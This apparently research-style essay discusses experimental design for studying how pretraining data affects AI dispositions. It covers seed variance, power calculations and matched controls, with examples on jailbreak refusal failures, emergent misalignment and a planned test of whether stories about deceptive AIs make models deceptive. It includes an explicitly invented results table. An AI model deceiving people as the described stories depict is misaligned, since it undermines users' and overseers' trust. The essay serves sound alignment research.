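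Tice and colleagues say that they could not afford more seeds and cite evidence that training is surprisingly stable from one seed to the next. This is mostly true for abilities. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion weights that differed only in their starting weights. The standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points across tests, and the noisiest test had only 100 questions.

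van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied 50 runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. The exceptions were two of the ten largest models, whose loss spiked during training and whose accuracy dropped. Individual answers were much less stable. Agreement between seeds was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

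Scores on tests of gender bias, the closest thing to a disposition in that study, varied widely. The researchers suspect that this reflects unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias. Either way, comparing two single runs on those tests could easily mislead.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about a disposition in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. For each of 25 corpora, they took three models, each with a billion weights, that differed only in their pretraining seed. They gave each model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, and measured how often the resulting 150 models failed to refuse harmful requests. The corpus accounted for 49% of the variance in this rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. Comparing two corpora using only one model from each reversed the ranking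 given by their six-model averages 23.4% of the time.

When a single model's failure rate was used to estimate the average for its corpus, the standard error was 3.44 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such models is √2 times as large, or 4.9 points, so chance alone would produce a gap larger than about 9.5 points less than one time in 20. This threshold is only a rough guide for other models and tests, but it helps in judging the filter that Tice and colleagues tested. Before post-training, the filter's effects of 14 and 18 points are well above the threshold. After post-training, the 10-point gap on the article questions with the "AI assistant" prompt barely reaches it, and the gaps of 4 to 5 points without that prompt are well below it.

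Using the same seed in both arms doesn't eliminate the noise between training runs. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, and the copies were only slightly more alike in which requests they refused than models with different seeds. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that changing only the starting weights, or only the data order, produces almost as much variation in loss as changing both. So an in-place edit rules out position as a confound, but it probably leaves nearly as much noise if researchers retrain from the beginning. Restarting both arms from a late checkpoint should reduce the noise, but the result may then apply only to that pretraining run.

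Repeating only the fine-tuning takes much less compute, and Baines and colleagues did this in one set of experiments. But in the study by Chang and colleagues, post-training seeds accounted for only 19 of the 51 percentage points of variance that did not come from the corpus. In random-removal controls, the choice of examples to remove also adds noise. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports that drawing a different random subset changed test scores about as much as changing the training seed, with a standard deviation of up to 0.56 points. Each repeat of a random-removal arm should therefore remove a new random subset.

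The amount of noise also depends on the measure. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned the same model three times to reason in Greek. Its accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a wider range than any effect they were studying, but all three versions reasoned almost entirely in Greek. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), an extra training stage raised average performance by 1.7 to 1.9 points with every seed, while its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. A particular disposition can therefore vary between seeds even when average performance is stable.

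Madaan and colleagues found that scores based on the probabilities a model assigns to answers were much less noisy, relative to their size, than counts of right and wrong answers. A study of deception could record both whether the model chose the deceptive option and the probability it assigned to that option.

### Six runs for one claim

Each pretraining run in the study by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 GPU hours. Aigazine's *AI alignment pretraining shows 45% misalignment reduction*, a news summary of the study, puts the cost of a run at around $35,000, or $1.75 per GPU hour. Six runs would take about 120,000 GPU hours and cost about $210,000. Manifund's *Exploring the benefits of alignment pretraining*, a grant proposal, estimates that one part of its project would need 11,750 GPU hours with one pretraining seed and 23,500 with two.

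Suppose a team has six training runs to test the claim that stories about AIs deceiving people make a model more deceptive. One language model writes three sets of stories, with the same story lengths and total number of tokens. In the first set, an AI deceives people; in the second, an AI is tempted to but stays honest; and in the third, surgeons face dilemmas unrelated to deception. The team inserts each set at the same places in a separate copy of the same corpus.

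The team should run the deceptive-AI and surgeon arms first, because the claim is about the difference between them. The honest-AI arm comes third and shows whether the AI's conduct matters or only the topic. The other three runs give each arm a second seed. If a run fails and the team can't repeat it, the honest-AI arm should go without a second seed.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a standard formula for the number of runs needed. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of Δ at the usual 5% significance level, when runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of σ, each arm needs about

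*n* = 2(3.24σ/Δ)²

runs. With σ at 3.44 points, as in the study by Chang and colleagues, two runs per arm can reliably detect a difference of about 11 points. Dropping the honest-AI arm would allow three runs for each of the others, but would lower this only to 9 points, so the third arm is worth having. A 5-point effect would need ten runs per arm, and a team that expects one shouldn't spend its six runs this way.

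The team should take σ from earlier work or from many small pilot runs, because two runs per arm are too few to estimate it well. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated σ at 4.4 points from three runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

The table shows four invented sets of results. Each cell gives the percentage of deceptive answers in the two runs of an arm.

| Deceptive AIs | Honest AIs | Surgeons | Verdict on the claim |
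|---|---|---|---|
| 34, 37 | 15, 18 | 21, 23 | Supported |
| 21, 24 | 9, 12 | 20, 22 | Not supported: only the honest AIs had an effect |
| 10, 12 | 9, 11 | 21, 23 | Contradicted: both kinds of AI story reduced deception |
| 20, 35 | 18, 21 | 22, 24 | Undecided: the two deceptive-AI runs disagree |

Without the surgeon arm, the second row would look like good evidence for the claim, because the deceptive-AI models give about twice as many deceptive answers as the honest-AI ones. In the third row, the stories would appear to have no effect.

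In the top row, both deceptive-AI runs score above all the others. This would happen one time in 15 even if the stories had no effect, so the size of the gap matters as well as the order. All three arms would fall into this exact order without overlapping one time in 90 by chance, but that figure applies only if the team predicted the order in advance. A lack of overlap is more convincing with more runs. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two web corpora with five seeds each, and the worst run on one corpus beats the best run on the other. If the corpora were equally good, all five runs on a given one would beat all five on the other only one time in 252.

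The team should publish every run separately, because averaging the deceptive-AI arm in the bottom row would hide the differences between its runs. O'Brien and colleagues warn that their averaged curves conceal this kind of variation, since misalignment appeared at very different times across their reinforcement learning runs.

Repeating post-training to reduce noise takes little compute. Aigazine puts post-training at about five hours per model on six GPUs, or 30 GPU hours. If the variance divides up as it did for Chang and colleagues, post-training each base model four times and averaging the results would reduce the standard deviation between runs by about 15%.

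Midtraining pilots could also save money. Tice and colleagues used 50 billion of each run's 550 billion tokens for midtraining, so if cost is proportional to tokens, about 11 midtraining runs would cost as much as one full run. The team could use pilots to find stories that have no effect or make the model incoherent. The pilots can't replace the full runs, because misaligned documents had opposite effects after post-training depending on whether Tice and colleagues added them throughout training or only late.

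### How close the match should be

A developer deciding whether to use a filter has good reason to reject close matching, which isolates the effect of losing only the harmful message. The real filter also has side effects, and these may determine whether it is worth using. In reply to a comment on their study, Tice and colleagues wrote that they did not expect to recommend filtering out text about AI. They thought perhaps the most important side effect would be a dramatic decline in how well models reason about AI, which could hamper the use of models in alignment research. Comparing the filtered model with a control that also lacked knowledge about AI would not show this decline.

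Developers also need to know how a source interacts with the rest of their data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes small trial runs that draw half their data from the existing mixture and half from a new source, partly to catch bad interactions early. Another advantage of studying a whole filter is that it is well defined. Anyone can run the same blocklist, but researchers may disagree about which parts of a story are content and which are style.

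The case for matching is that filters and corpora change. A drop in deception after applying one blocklist to one set of web pages is weak evidence about what another blocklist would do. If researchers know that stories about deceptive AIs cause the problem, they can apply that knowledge to any corpus and keep the harmless technical writing that a crude filter would delete.

Unmatched comparisons can also produce effects that disappear under a better control. When Yang and colleagues applied their paraphrase control to a study reporting that language models were sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style in medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. Their method still detected gender bias when models guessed people's occupations, so a strict control doesn't remove every effect.

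*Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports an audit of 18 published claims that some meaningful part of a model's input improves its predictions. Only one claim had a control that removed that part while preserving the other information, the model and the training procedure. Eleven controls failed to meet at least one of these conditions, and the papers gave too little detail to judge the other six. The audit covered only nine studies, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

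A control can also remove part of the effect being measured, if it matches on something through which the cause acts. Epidemiologists call this overmatching. For example, a story about an AI that considers lying and decides against it still introduces the idea that an AI might lie. If that idea is what makes a model deceptive, models in the honest-AI and deceptive-AI arms will deceive equally often, and comparing them will show no effect.

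The choice of control can reverse a result. Tice and colleagues tested post-trained models on the article questions with the "AI assistant" prompt. The model trained on misaligned documents scored 14 points worse than the model trained on aligned documents, but 14 points better than the model trained on neither. Only the second comparison shows what would happen if a developer added the misaligned documents to its existing data. Subtracting a secure-code baseline, as Schreiber and Goldstein do, can also hide harm that a company would care about.

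Researchers can avoid some of these problems by matching only what a rival explanation requires. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests whether a mixture of four kinds of harmful data causes broad misalignment merely because it is varied. The control is a harmless mixture with the same number of tokens, divided equally among four domains. The insecure code and bad medical advice already had harmless counterparts, but the financial and sports advice did not. Writing new ones would have introduced a difference in authorship, so the researchers used two sets of technical questions and answers instead. To test the effect of variety, the control had to be equally varied but didn't have to cover the same topics.
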